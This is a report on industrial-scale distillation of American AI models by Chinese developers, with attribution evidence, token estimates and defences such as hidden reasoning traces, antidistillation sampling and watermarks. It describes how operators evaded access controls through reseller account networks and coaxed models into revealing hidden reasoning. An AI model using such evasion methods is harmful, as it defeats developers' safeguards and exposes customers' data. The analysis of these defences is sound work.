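Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in naming the companies. It relied on internet addresses, shared payment methods, coordinated timing and metadata (the technical information that accompanies each request). Anthropic traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms.

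Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and found that the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch quickly to a better model, so the match with MiniMax's product plans is stronger evidence than the switch.

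Outsiders could not check any of this because Anthropic did not publish the records. Anthropic also had an interest in how people interpreted the campaigns. It supports American export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China, and it argued that Chinese developers' rapid progress depended significantly on capabilities taken from American models. If so, that progress would not show that the controls had failed.

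Google and OpenAI, like Anthropic, said in February that Chinese companies were harvesting their intellectual property in coordinated campaigns, according to Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026). OpenAI described DeepSeek's conduct to the House Select Committee on China. Just Security, a law and policy journal, quotes OpenAI as saying that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect the outputs of American models for distillation, and got around OpenAI's restrictions by sending requests through intermediaries that hid their source. OpenAI's account was more specific than the press reports about R1 in January 2025, but evidence that DeepSeek collected outputs does not establish which of its models it trained on them.

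### How the companies got access

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Developers there can still reach it through resellers, known as "transfer stations", which control large numbers of accounts and pass customers' requests along. Some accounts belong to invented people, and others rely on stolen payment cards or credentials. Resellers spread the traffic across Anthropic's API and the cloud platforms that offer its models. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replacing each account that was banned.

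This market continued despite tighter rules. A congressional committee's report, summarised in April by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, found that American developers had restricted access after DeepSeek's distillation, but Chinese users and companies still had it. The software for relaying requests was public, and people had made about 11,000 modified copies of two code collections that the committee examined.

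That many copies suggests a market serving far more than a handful of AI companies. Resellers mix distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which hides the distillers and makes it harder to tell who sent each request. A developer that attributes a whole network of accounts to one company may therefore count other customers' requests too.

Using many accounts also keeps each one under all but the strictest query quotas. Anthropic's February figures work out to an average of about 670 exchanges per account over the whole campaign.

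### Alibaba and Kimi K3

In late June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of what it called the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. It said operators tied to Alibaba had conducted more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts. That was more than the three companies' February totals combined.

American officials made their own accusations the following month, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 15 July. CyberScoop quoted Moonshot as saying K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but outperformed the other models Moonshot had tested. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot on X of covertly distilling American models, including Fable 5, then Anthropic's best generally available model. He called this stealing American technology, and Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department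 official, called it a "heist".

Several AI researchers responded that officials had given no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot, pointed out that Fable 5 had become public on 1 July, two weeks before K3's launch, and suggested sarcastically that this was too little time to train a frontier model. Nathan Lambert also objected that the timing did not fit.

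Xian's dates make it very unlikely that K3 learned most of its abilities from Fable 5, because pre-training a frontier model takes weeks or months and testing it takes more time. Moonshot could have done a small amount of late fine-tuning on Fable 5's outputs, since training s1 on its thousand examples took only 26 minutes, although K3 is a far larger model. But the joke doesn't refute the broader accusation, because Moonshot could have trained K3 on outputs from older Claude models, which had been available for much longer.

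### The joint advisory and its dates

On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and another Chinese developer, StepFun, of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

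The agencies went further than Anthropic had in February, describing distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a company can run a large distillation campaign and still depend more on its own research. Judging how important distillation was would require knowing how much the student models gained from it. The agencies also called DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had stated in its paper that the figure covered only the final training of V3, excluding earlier research and experiments.

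The advisory is less reliable on details. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, before most of the 12 American models existed.

| American models on the list | Released | Available before R1? | Available by mid-2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
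| Claude 3.7, previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 | February to May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Borderline |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | August and September 2025 | No | No |

The other two entries are "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not names OpenAI used. The first could mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025. The second is probably GPT-4.1 nano, also from April 2025.

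One likely explanation is that the agencies used "R1" and "V3" for whole families of models. DeepSeek released an improved V3 in March 2025, an improved R1 in May, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. Any of the American models could have helped train at least one of these. Similarly, the agencies wrote in the advisory that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, about three weeks after M2 came out. They may have meant M2.1, an update that MiniMax released in December.

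Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, so broad family names would not explain how DeepSeek could have used it by mid-2025. The agencies may have combined evidence from a longer period and forgotten to change the end date. They may also have listed every American model that DeepSeek used, including those it only tested or compared with its own. These explanations are guesses, since the agencies did not publish their evidence.

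The list neither confirms nor refutes DeepSeek's claim that the original R1 did not learn by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. It omits o1, the reasoning model that R1 most resembled. It includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available early enough to be used in training R1, but DeepSeek had already acknowledged some indirect exposure to OpenAI's outputs through its pre-training data.

The entry on Moonshot has problems too. It includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with a permissive licence, so Moonshot would not have needed a fraudulent account to distil it. The agencies also repeated the accusation about Kimi K3, writing that Moonshot had extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train it, but they did not address the two-week gap.

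China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the ministry called distillation a neutral and widely used technique. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that it said the claims had no factual evidence or legal basis. The complaint about evidence is reasonable, given what the agencies chose to publish. The argument about neutrality doesn't address the agencies' main objection, which was that companies had disguised their access and broken the developers' terms. The agencies themselves had called distillation legitimate and useful.

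### Claude behind other companies' chatbots

Anthropic published far more detail on 10 September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The report accused seven Chinese companies, including every company named in the advisory except StepFun. The table gives Anthropic's figures.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What Anthropic said the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Collected reasoning traces to train its Qwen models |
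| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Answered some of its own customers with Claude and kept exchanges for training |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Did the same with some requests from programmers |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Collected reasoning traces and used Claude to clean them up |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own customers' conversations to Claude |
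| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Bought other people's conversations with Claude |
| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Set up a reselling service through a shell company |

Alibaba's total overlaps with the 28.8 million exchanges from June, so adding the two would count some exchanges twice. The June figure averages 640,000 exchanges a day, and the September figure averages about 1.6 million, with a peak of nearly 3 million. The campaign may have grown, or Anthropic may have since traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

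The totals also cover different kinds of use. Alibaba had Claude help build its research infrastructure and work on new model designs, much as another company might use it to write software. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up outputs it had already collected. Xiaomi used Claude to reconstruct the programming projects its customers had been working on and to judge the quality of answers. All of these uses could help a rival build a better model, but the companies' totals are not necessarily counts of training examples.

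In a new tactic, Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly had Claude answer some of their own customers' requests. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude, mostly to the larger Opus models, and showed customers the replies as if its own Kimi model had written them. It used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. DeepSeek had Claude answer selected customers who were using other companies' programming tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code.

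This gave both companies realistic questions along with Claude's answers. RAND's SL3 includes blocking queries that look like part of a distillation attempt, but these questions came from people who wanted help, so their wording would not have revealed the distillation. Some of the apparent quality of Kimi and DeepSeek may also have been Claude's, at least for customers whose requests the companies forwarded.

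The customers had no reason to think that an American company would receive their data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot sent it surveillance footage from a user probably affiliated with the Chinese military and login details entered by an engineer at a Chinese state company, and DeepSeek sent it login details for a Russian government database. If these accounts are accurate, distillation also exposed secrets from the Chinese companies' customers to an American company.

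SenseTime's case shows that a company can obtain a teacher model's outputs without contacting the model's developer. SenseTime allegedly bought its examples from data vendors, whereas Vicuna in 2023 used conversations that users had posted publicly. Some resellers record users' conversations without their knowledge and sell them. Anthropic said SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs. This makes the accusation more credible, because Anthropic could see what the outputs were for as well as how many the company collected.

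The September disclosure also weakens the official account of Kimi K3. Anthropic wrote that only one distillation case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, and it described Z.ai trying to extract Fable's hacking skills before giving up because of the model's safeguards. It described Moonshot extracting reasoning traces from other Claude models. The government may have had evidence that Anthropic lacked or left out. But Anthropic was best placed to see requests to Fable 5, and its disclosure, two days after the advisory, did not confirm that Moonshot had taken significant data from that model. The disclosure does support the simpler claim that Moonshot was distilling Claude on a large scale in the months around K3's launch.

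Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Moonshot had not answered CyberScoop's questions about K3 in July either.

### OpenAI's case against Moonshot

On 30 September, OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which customers are not supposed to see. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators manipulated the models into writing out this reasoning, without breaking the company's encryption or getting into its databases. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw that allowed this.

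OpenAI first noticed a small amount of this activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it observed 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. The number of users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the campaign. It did not know whether all the users were connected, but it attributed a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot.

In the CyberScoop report *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, Johnson (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no technical evidence or reasoning for this attribution. OpenAI told him it was withholding further information for security reasons. That is plausible, since explaining how it identified the users could help them avoid detection in future, but outsiders have only the company's word for it. Anthropic had at least described the kinds of evidence that led it to Moonshot.

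Anthropic's accusations make OpenAI's more believable, though the two are not fully independent. Anthropic shares technical indicators of distillation with other developers and the authorities, and it sometimes relied on partners' observations in making its own attributions. A mistake by one company could therefore spread to the others and to the authorities.

Sixteen thousand prompts over two days is far below Anthropic's figures, and averages only four per user. The prompts could still be valuable if each successful one yielded a full reasoning trace. However, the busiest days came more than a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, so most of the campaign could have helped only with later models or updates to K3.

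OpenAI described a much larger effort against suspicious accounts in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), the company had been banning thousands of accounts a week, sometimes tens of thousands, with a marked increase over the summer. It removed whole networks of linked accounts at a time and called on Congress to act. Because one reseller can operate thousands of accounts for many customers, the number of bans does not measure how many companies were distilling OpenAI's models or how much they had already collected.

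## How much capability distillation carried to rivals

If Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures are accurate, Chinese developers collected a very large amount of text from American models. It is harder to tell how much this improved their own models. American officials consider distillation the main reason Chinese models came so close to American ones, while several researchers who train models regard it as a useful head start.

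### The case that distillation was central

American export controls have left Chinese developers short of computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Chinese models still stayed within months of the best American ones, so something else must have made up for the shortage.

Distillation is an obvious possible explanation for rivals' gains in capability. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that once an American model has answered a difficult question, a Chinese team can keep the answer and train on it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and AsiaOne published its findings in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). In November 2024, two months after OpenAI previewed o1,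 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers, having another OpenAI model translate them, and training a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples.

An American official told Reuters that the US government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap narrowed. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes distillation as transferring capabilities "with minimal performance loss".

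*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, makes the most direct argument that distillation has kept Chinese models close to American ones. The institute notes that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by a few months since early 2025. It argues that a repeated cycle of distilling a new American model and releasing a Chinese one explains such a steady lag better than independent innovation does, and that America's lead might be far longer without distillation.

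Anthropic's own explanation, published in a May paper, includes Chinese companies' talent and use of loopholes as well as distillation, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Distillation Attacks Let China Nearly Match US AI Models*.

### The case that it was a head start

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI made the opposing case in February, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, and again in August, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. He argued that distilled text helps mainly in the early part of post-training, when a model learns from worked examples. A long period of reinforcement learning follows, and most of its computing power goes to generating the student model's own attempts, which another model cannot do for it.

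The mathematics of RL explains why. Each update should reflect the text the student would write itself. To learn from a teacher's text instead, a developer would have to multiply the effect of each example by

w = q(y) / p(y)

where q(y) is the probability that the student would write text y, and p(y) is the probability that the teacher would. Suppose the student gives every token a probability just 1 percent lower than the teacher does. For a trace of 6,000 tokens, w is 0.99⁶⁰⁰⁰, which is less than 10⁻²⁶, so the example counts for practically nothing. A developer can leave out the correction, but that is just ordinary distillation again.

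Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra made a similar argument in June in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*. He described distilled examples as a "cold start" for RL, which can't improve a model that never succeeds. For example, a base model that solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts will succeed at least once on only 1.6 percent of those problems if it gets 16 attempts at each. If training on a teacher's traces first raises its success rate to one in ten, that figure becomes 81 percent.

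Millidge pointed out that a developer can also get started without a teacher, by generating many attempts, training on the correct ones and repeating. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason by RL alone. In his view, the hard parts of RL are building varied problems that a model cannot cheat on and scoring the attempts reliably, and a developer must do both itself.

This shows that a developer can manage without distillation but needs more computing power to do so. In the example, the untrained model would need 1,000 attempts at a problem to have a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once. Chinese developers are short of computing power, so distillation could still matter a good deal to them even if Millidge is right.

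Lambert also questioned whether Chinese developers depend on the strongest American models. Researchers building Olmo and OpenThoughts, two projects that publish their training data, found it very hard to improve their results by switching to stronger teachers. The best teacher was often an unexpected, smaller model. Open-weight teachers may be easier to use because a developer can run and modify them. A Chinese company that lost access to Claude could therefore turn to another Chinese company's model, although that model might have been trained on Claude's outputs.

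Lambert made an exception for subjects where a developer has no training process of its own and a small set of answers from a leading model can produce a very large improvement. His example was CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American developers were far ahead. In February he also considered Claude's skill at long tasks with tools unusually worth copying.

Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, attributed Chinese developers' distillation to a shortage of data. American developers buy worked solutions from companies that pay experts to write them, and Xu found no comparable industry when he visited China. He thought independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot distilled because they were desperate for good data, whereas a company like Alibaba could use data from its other businesses. If American developers cut off access, he expected Chinese developers to be set back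 temporarily while Chinese data suppliers filled the gap.

Xu wrote about four months after Anthropic's February disclosure, which named only independent companies. Anthropic has since attributed the largest campaign against it to Alibaba and also accused Xiaomi. Large companies evidently wanted Claude's outputs despite having other data, though they might still cope better than independent companies without those outputs.

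Lambert and Millidge both work for developers that train on other models' outputs, so they have an interest in defending the practice, just as Anthropic has an interest in stressing its importance.

### What the exchanges amount to in tokens

Anthropic measures distillation campaigns in exchanges, and one exchange can be a short reply or a long program. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that the February campaigns totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens.

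The true figure may be much lower. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) quotes the American agencies' advisory as describing "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which suggests roughly 1,000 tokens per exchange if taken literally. Programming agents also work in small steps, each of which could count as an exchange. If Claude takes 20 steps to finish a task and writes 1,000 tokens at each one, the distiller gets only 20,000 tokens of new text from those 20 exchanges.

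To judge these amounts, it helps to know how much text a developer uses in pre-training. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, and V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time. Its training text therefore came to about

3.4 × 10²⁴ / (6 × 37 × 10⁹) ≈ 15 trillion tokens

The table compares the campaigns against Claude with that total. The last column leaves out Anthropic's overlapping June figure for Alibaba.

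| Tokens per exchange | February's three campaigns (16 million exchanges) | Alibaba, May to July (151 million) | All counted campaigns (206 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 billion (0.1% of 15 trillion) | 151 billion (1%) | 206 billion (1.4%) |
| 10,000 | 160 billion (1.1%) | 1.5 trillion (10%) | 2.1 trillion (14%) |
| 25,000 | 400 billion (2.7%) | 3.8 trillion (25%) | 5.2 trillion (34%) |

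The total in the last column was split among six companies. Even under the highest assumption, Alibaba's campaign yielded only a quarter as much text as DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, so Alibaba would still have needed its own base model.

Fine-tuning requires far less data. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples from R1 came to about 4.3 billion tokens. Lambert says fine-tuning datasets have typically contained around a million prompts, and the one for Olmo 3 came to 20 billion tokens. Alibaba's campaign involved almost 190 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek had examples. Even at 1,000 tokens per exchange, it would have yielded seven times as much text as the Olmo 3 dataset.

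The campaigns as a whole were therefore large enough to matter. Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in February were too few to make much difference, but DeepSeek had over 12 million more in July.

The number of exchanges does not measure how much a student model improved, and many of the exchanges may never have become training examples. Lambert also says that adding a particular teacher's outputs sometimes makes a student worse. A proper test would require training the same model with and without the collected text, and only the companies that hold the text could do that.

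Epoch AI used public models to estimate roughly how much compute distillation saves. Distilling R1 into Qwen models cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on science questions and at least a hundredfold in mathematics. The saving across many subjects is probably smaller. Olmo 3 outperformed comparable open models despite training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one of the reasons. Epoch AI guessed, with low confidence, that distillation could cut the compute a developer needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

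Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines more than 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5, released almost six months earlier, scored 150. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about eleven times as much computing power to train as Kimi K2.5. At the rate Aschenbrenner assumed, six months of better algorithms would account for a factor of about 1.8, leaving a factor of about six unexplained. Distillation might explain much of that, but so might good engineering, a focus on benchmarks, or an error in the estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch AI labels speculative.

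### How the capability gap changed

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by the Washington think tank SCSP, tracks the gap on Epoch AI's index. Its figures for 2023 to 2025 are approximate because SCSP read them off a chart. The April figures come from Epoch AI's own data.

| Date | Leading American model | Leading Chinese model | Gap in ECI points |
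|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | – | – | About 26 |
| January 2025 | o1, 142 | DeepSeek-R1, 139 | About 3 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 154 | Kimi K2 Thinking, 145 | About 9 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159 | Kimi K2.6, 152 | About 8 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 163 | Kimi K3, 158 | 5 |

The gap can also be measured in months, from the date an American model first reached a score to the release of a Chinese model that matched it. By that measure, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, ranging from four to 14. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. In December, Lambert and Brand (2026) estimated in *Podcast #21* that the Chinese models were four to six months behind.

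Other measures give very different results. Stanford's AI Index found a gap of only 2.7 percent between the US and China in March 2026 and called it effectively closed, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3, which beat Fable 5 on 12 of them.

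By December the gap looked much wider on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"). But Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more questions that it keeps private. The Kimi model fell from fourth under the old tests to twelfth under the new ones. Chinese models may have been weaker than the old benchmarks suggested, perhaps because distillation had copied a narrow set of skills or because developers had concentrated on well-known tests.

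### Why the gap does not identify its cause

SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation", and the dates support its caution. The gap shrank from about 26 points to three by January 2025, but most of the exchanges Anthropic has counted took place in 2026. The gap then widened during 2025, when the American agencies say distillation campaigns were already under way. However, earlier campaigns could have gone unnoticed. American progress also sped up after the first reasoning models, from six ECI points a year to 14, according to Epoch AI, so Chinese developers could have gained a lot from distillation and still lost ground.

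The steady lag that impressed the America First Policy Institute could also arise without any distillation. Suppose that capability depends on computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, that this product grows by a factor of g each year for both sides, and that the follower always has 1/k as much as the leader. The follower's lag in years is then

lag = ln k / ln g

which never changes. Spending on final training runs has grown about 2.4-fold a year and Aschenbrenner thought algorithms improved about threefold, so g is roughly 7. A follower with a tenth of the leader's resources would trail by 14 months. If it found a way to make those resources go three times as far, it would trail by about seven, which happens to match Epoch AI's average. These inputs are rough, and distillation is only one way to get such a saving. A developer could also get it from published methods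 or better engineering.

Other things changed at the same time. In *Open models recap* (July 2026), Lambert and Brand said Chinese developers had gained access to many more chips over the previous six to nine months, including chips in countries such as Malaysia. Brand thought a model released by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, was very likely trained entirely on Chinese chips. Developers also seemed to be buying more training data, and because they had fewer customers, they needed fewer chips to serve them. Brand also described teams of 200 or 300 people who all concentrated on making one model good. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

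The best evidence that distillation helped Chinese developers would be for their lag to grow after American developers suddenly blocked it, while chips, data and staff stayed the same. The wider gap in December 2026 does not provide that evidence, because the tests changed too. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) still think distillation deserves particular attention, partly because it may be easier to fix than chip smuggling or espionage.

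### What a thief gets that a distiller does not

The table compares a state that steals a frontier model's weights with a company that distils the same model through ordinary or disguised accounts.

| | Thief | Distiller |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Possibly a year or more to get in, then days to start using the model | Weeks to collect outputs, then weeks or months of training |
| Remaining capability gap | None at first | Four to six months for Chinese developers in late 2026, from all causes |
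| Computing power | Enough to run the model | A base model, fine-tuning and RL |
| Safeguards lost | All of them, with some further training | The teacher's safeguards do not protect the student, but they limit what the distiller can collect |
| Chance of detection | One successful copy may go unnoticed | High for large campaigns, low for small ones |

A thief's advantage in capability fades as the frontier advances. At 14 ECI points a year, a stolen model that the thief could not improve would be seven points behind after six months, about as far behind as open-weight models were in early 2026. A government that steals a model already on sale therefore gains perhaps half a year over waiting for a good open-weight one. It may gain more if it has skilled developers, who could keep training the stolen model or use it as a teacher without any limits.

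Even running a large stolen model takes expensive hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Brand said that just loading its weights takes a full server of Nvidia's B300 chips. Serving many people would take more hardware.

The difference in safeguards matters most for dangerous abilities. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in an April 2026 memo that distillation lets foreign developers strip out security protocols, ASIS International reported. The student model has only the safeguards its developer adds. But a distiller, unlike a thief who has the weights, is limited by what the teacher refuses to do. A teacher that refuses to write attack software provides few examples of it, as Z.ai reportedly found with Fable.

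A distiller has to keep sending requests, which gives the developer many chances to notice, as Anthropic did with MiniMax. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* describes work at the University of Science and Technology of China on tools for avoiding detection. Being caught also sets a distiller back less, since it can get new accounts from a reseller and keeps the outputs it already has.

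### Models that customers never see

Distillers rely on models that companies offer to users, as Toner told the Senate. They cannot distill a model that a company uses only internally, but a thief can still copy its weights.

Companies often have stronger models than the ones they sell. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it until the following April. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, R1 was about three ECI points behind o1 and more than seven behind o3, based on the score o3 later received. The second gap is less certain because the o3 that OpenAI had in December may have differed from the one it released.

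Distillers can still gain some of a withheld model's ability indirectly, by distilling a product that was trained on the withheld model's output. Lambert says frontier developers keep certain models internal and use them to generate training data for their products. He thinks a mid-sized Claude Sonnet model once outperformed the larger Claude Opus model then on sale largely because Anthropic had distilled internal versions of Opus into it.

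Keeping a model from most customers does not stop rivals from developing the same ability. Lambert judged that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 matched the hacking skills of Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview within six months. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from a visitor's computer through a flaw in Firefox. Xu had predicted that limited releases of Mythos and Fable would change little, because many Chinese developers did not need to distil them.

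Lambert expects no leading developer to abandon its API soon. A company might still temporarily withhold its best model if the model were more valuable for research than for sale. Epoch AI expects frontier companies to increasingly use their own models to speed up AI research, which could widen their lead over rivals even if the rivals' computing power kept pace. Distillers would get nothing from a withheld model until the company sold access to it or to a product trained on its outputs, whereas a thief could use it for research immediately.

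An internal model should be easier to guard than one with millions of customers. It doesn't need a connection to the public internet, so a company could keep it on an isolated network like the one RAND proposed for SL5, as long as its researchers could still work with it there.

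## Defences against distillation and what they achieved, 2025–2026

A developer that sells access to a model cannot stop customers from keeping the model's answers. The developer can hide the most useful text, make the outputs worse to train on, mark them, or find distillers and close their accounts. Most of these defences also affect honest customers.

### Hiding the reasoning

Customers of GPT, Claude and Gemini see only summaries of the models' reasoning traces, but a model working on a long task needs its earlier reasoning at each new step. Some APIs therefore give the customer's software an encrypted copy of the trace, which the software sends back with the next request. A distiller can try to misuse that copy or get the model to write its reasoning into the answer.

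OpenAI strengthened its protection against both in GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for its reasoning. Classifiers, which are AI models that sort text into categories, check customers' requests and the model's outputs. They also check the instructions the model sends to outside tools, because these could reveal its reasoning too. OpenAI ties each encrypted trace to the conversation that produced it and discards the trace if an earlier part of the conversation changes.

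That last measure also affects ordinary software developers. A program that runs a long task often shortens old messages to save money, but with GPT-6.2, shortening a message can erase the reasoning that came after it. The model then has to repeat that reasoning, which costs more, takes longer and may give a worse answer. OpenAI advises developers to add new messages only at the end of a conversation, and offers a tool that shortens conversations without losing the later reasoning.

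Hiding reasoning traces also makes it harder for users to check a model's work. O'Shei (2026) objects in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that users pay for this text and need it to supervise AI agents. A trace is not always reliable, but it often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, and a user who sees it in time can stop the agent before it deletes something.

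This is a serious drawback, because OpenAI's own research found reasoning traces very useful for monitoring. The developer can still read them, but it may not know what a particular customer wanted the agent to do. A summary helps with monitoring only if it includes the worrying step. Summaries do have a safety benefit, which Javaheri and colleagues mention, in that they can keep a model from revealing passwords and access keys that appear in its reasoning.

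### Answers that teach badly

In 2025, Savani and colleagues proposed antidistillation sampling, which changes how a model chooses each token so that its text becomes less useful for training. The developer needs a proxy student, a model of its own that stands in for the distiller's. If p(x) is the teacher's normal probability for the next token x, the altered probability is

p′(x) = p(x) exp(λΔ(x)) / Σᵧ p(y) exp(λΔ(y))

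where λ sets the strength of the poisoning and Δ(x) estimates how much harm the token would do to a student. More exactly,

Δ(x) = ∇ℓ(θ) · ∇ ln s(x; θ)

Here θ stands for the proxy student's weights, s(x; θ) is the probability the student gives to x, and ℓ is its loss on a task the developer wants to protect, such as mathematics. Training on x moves the weights in the direction ∇ ln s(x; θ). If Δ(x) is positive, that step raises the loss, so the student gets worse at the task.

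Calculating this separately for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. The method instead compares two copies of the proxy student, one of which has had its weights moved slightly in the direction that raises the loss:

Δ(x) ≈ [ln s(x; θ + ε∇ℓ) − ln s(x; θ)] / ε

Suppose a teacher solving an equation has three possible next tokens. The probabilities and values of Δ in this table are invented.

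| Next token begins | Δ | No poisoning | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual correct step | −0.5 | 70% | 58.6% | 24.0% |
| A correct but roundabout step | +0.5 | 25% | 34.5% | 63.3% |
| A mistake | +0.5 | 5% | 6.9% | 12.7% |

With strong poisoning, the teacher usually takes the roundabout route, which gives the student a poor example. The teacher also makes mistakes more than twice as often, including in its answers to honest customers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes the leading methods of this kind as impractical because they significantly weaken the teacher as well as the student. It proposes rewriting the traces after the teacher has produced them.

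In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended subtly altering only the responses to suspected distillers. Most customers would be unaffected, but anyone wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it. A customer who is refused an answer at least knows to complain or go elsewhere. The agencies also reported that the Chinese companies try to detect such countermeasures by testing the quality of what they collect.

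### Marks that a student inherits

A developer can instead mark its model's outputs so it can later recognise other models trained on them. One way is to secretly divide the vocabulary into two halves and make its model slightly favour one. A model trained on enough of this text may pick up the same preference.

Suppose an investigator collects 1,000 tokens from a suspected student and finds 560 from the favoured half. A model with no preference would produce 500 on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 15.8. The result is 3.8 standard deviations above that average, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tests.

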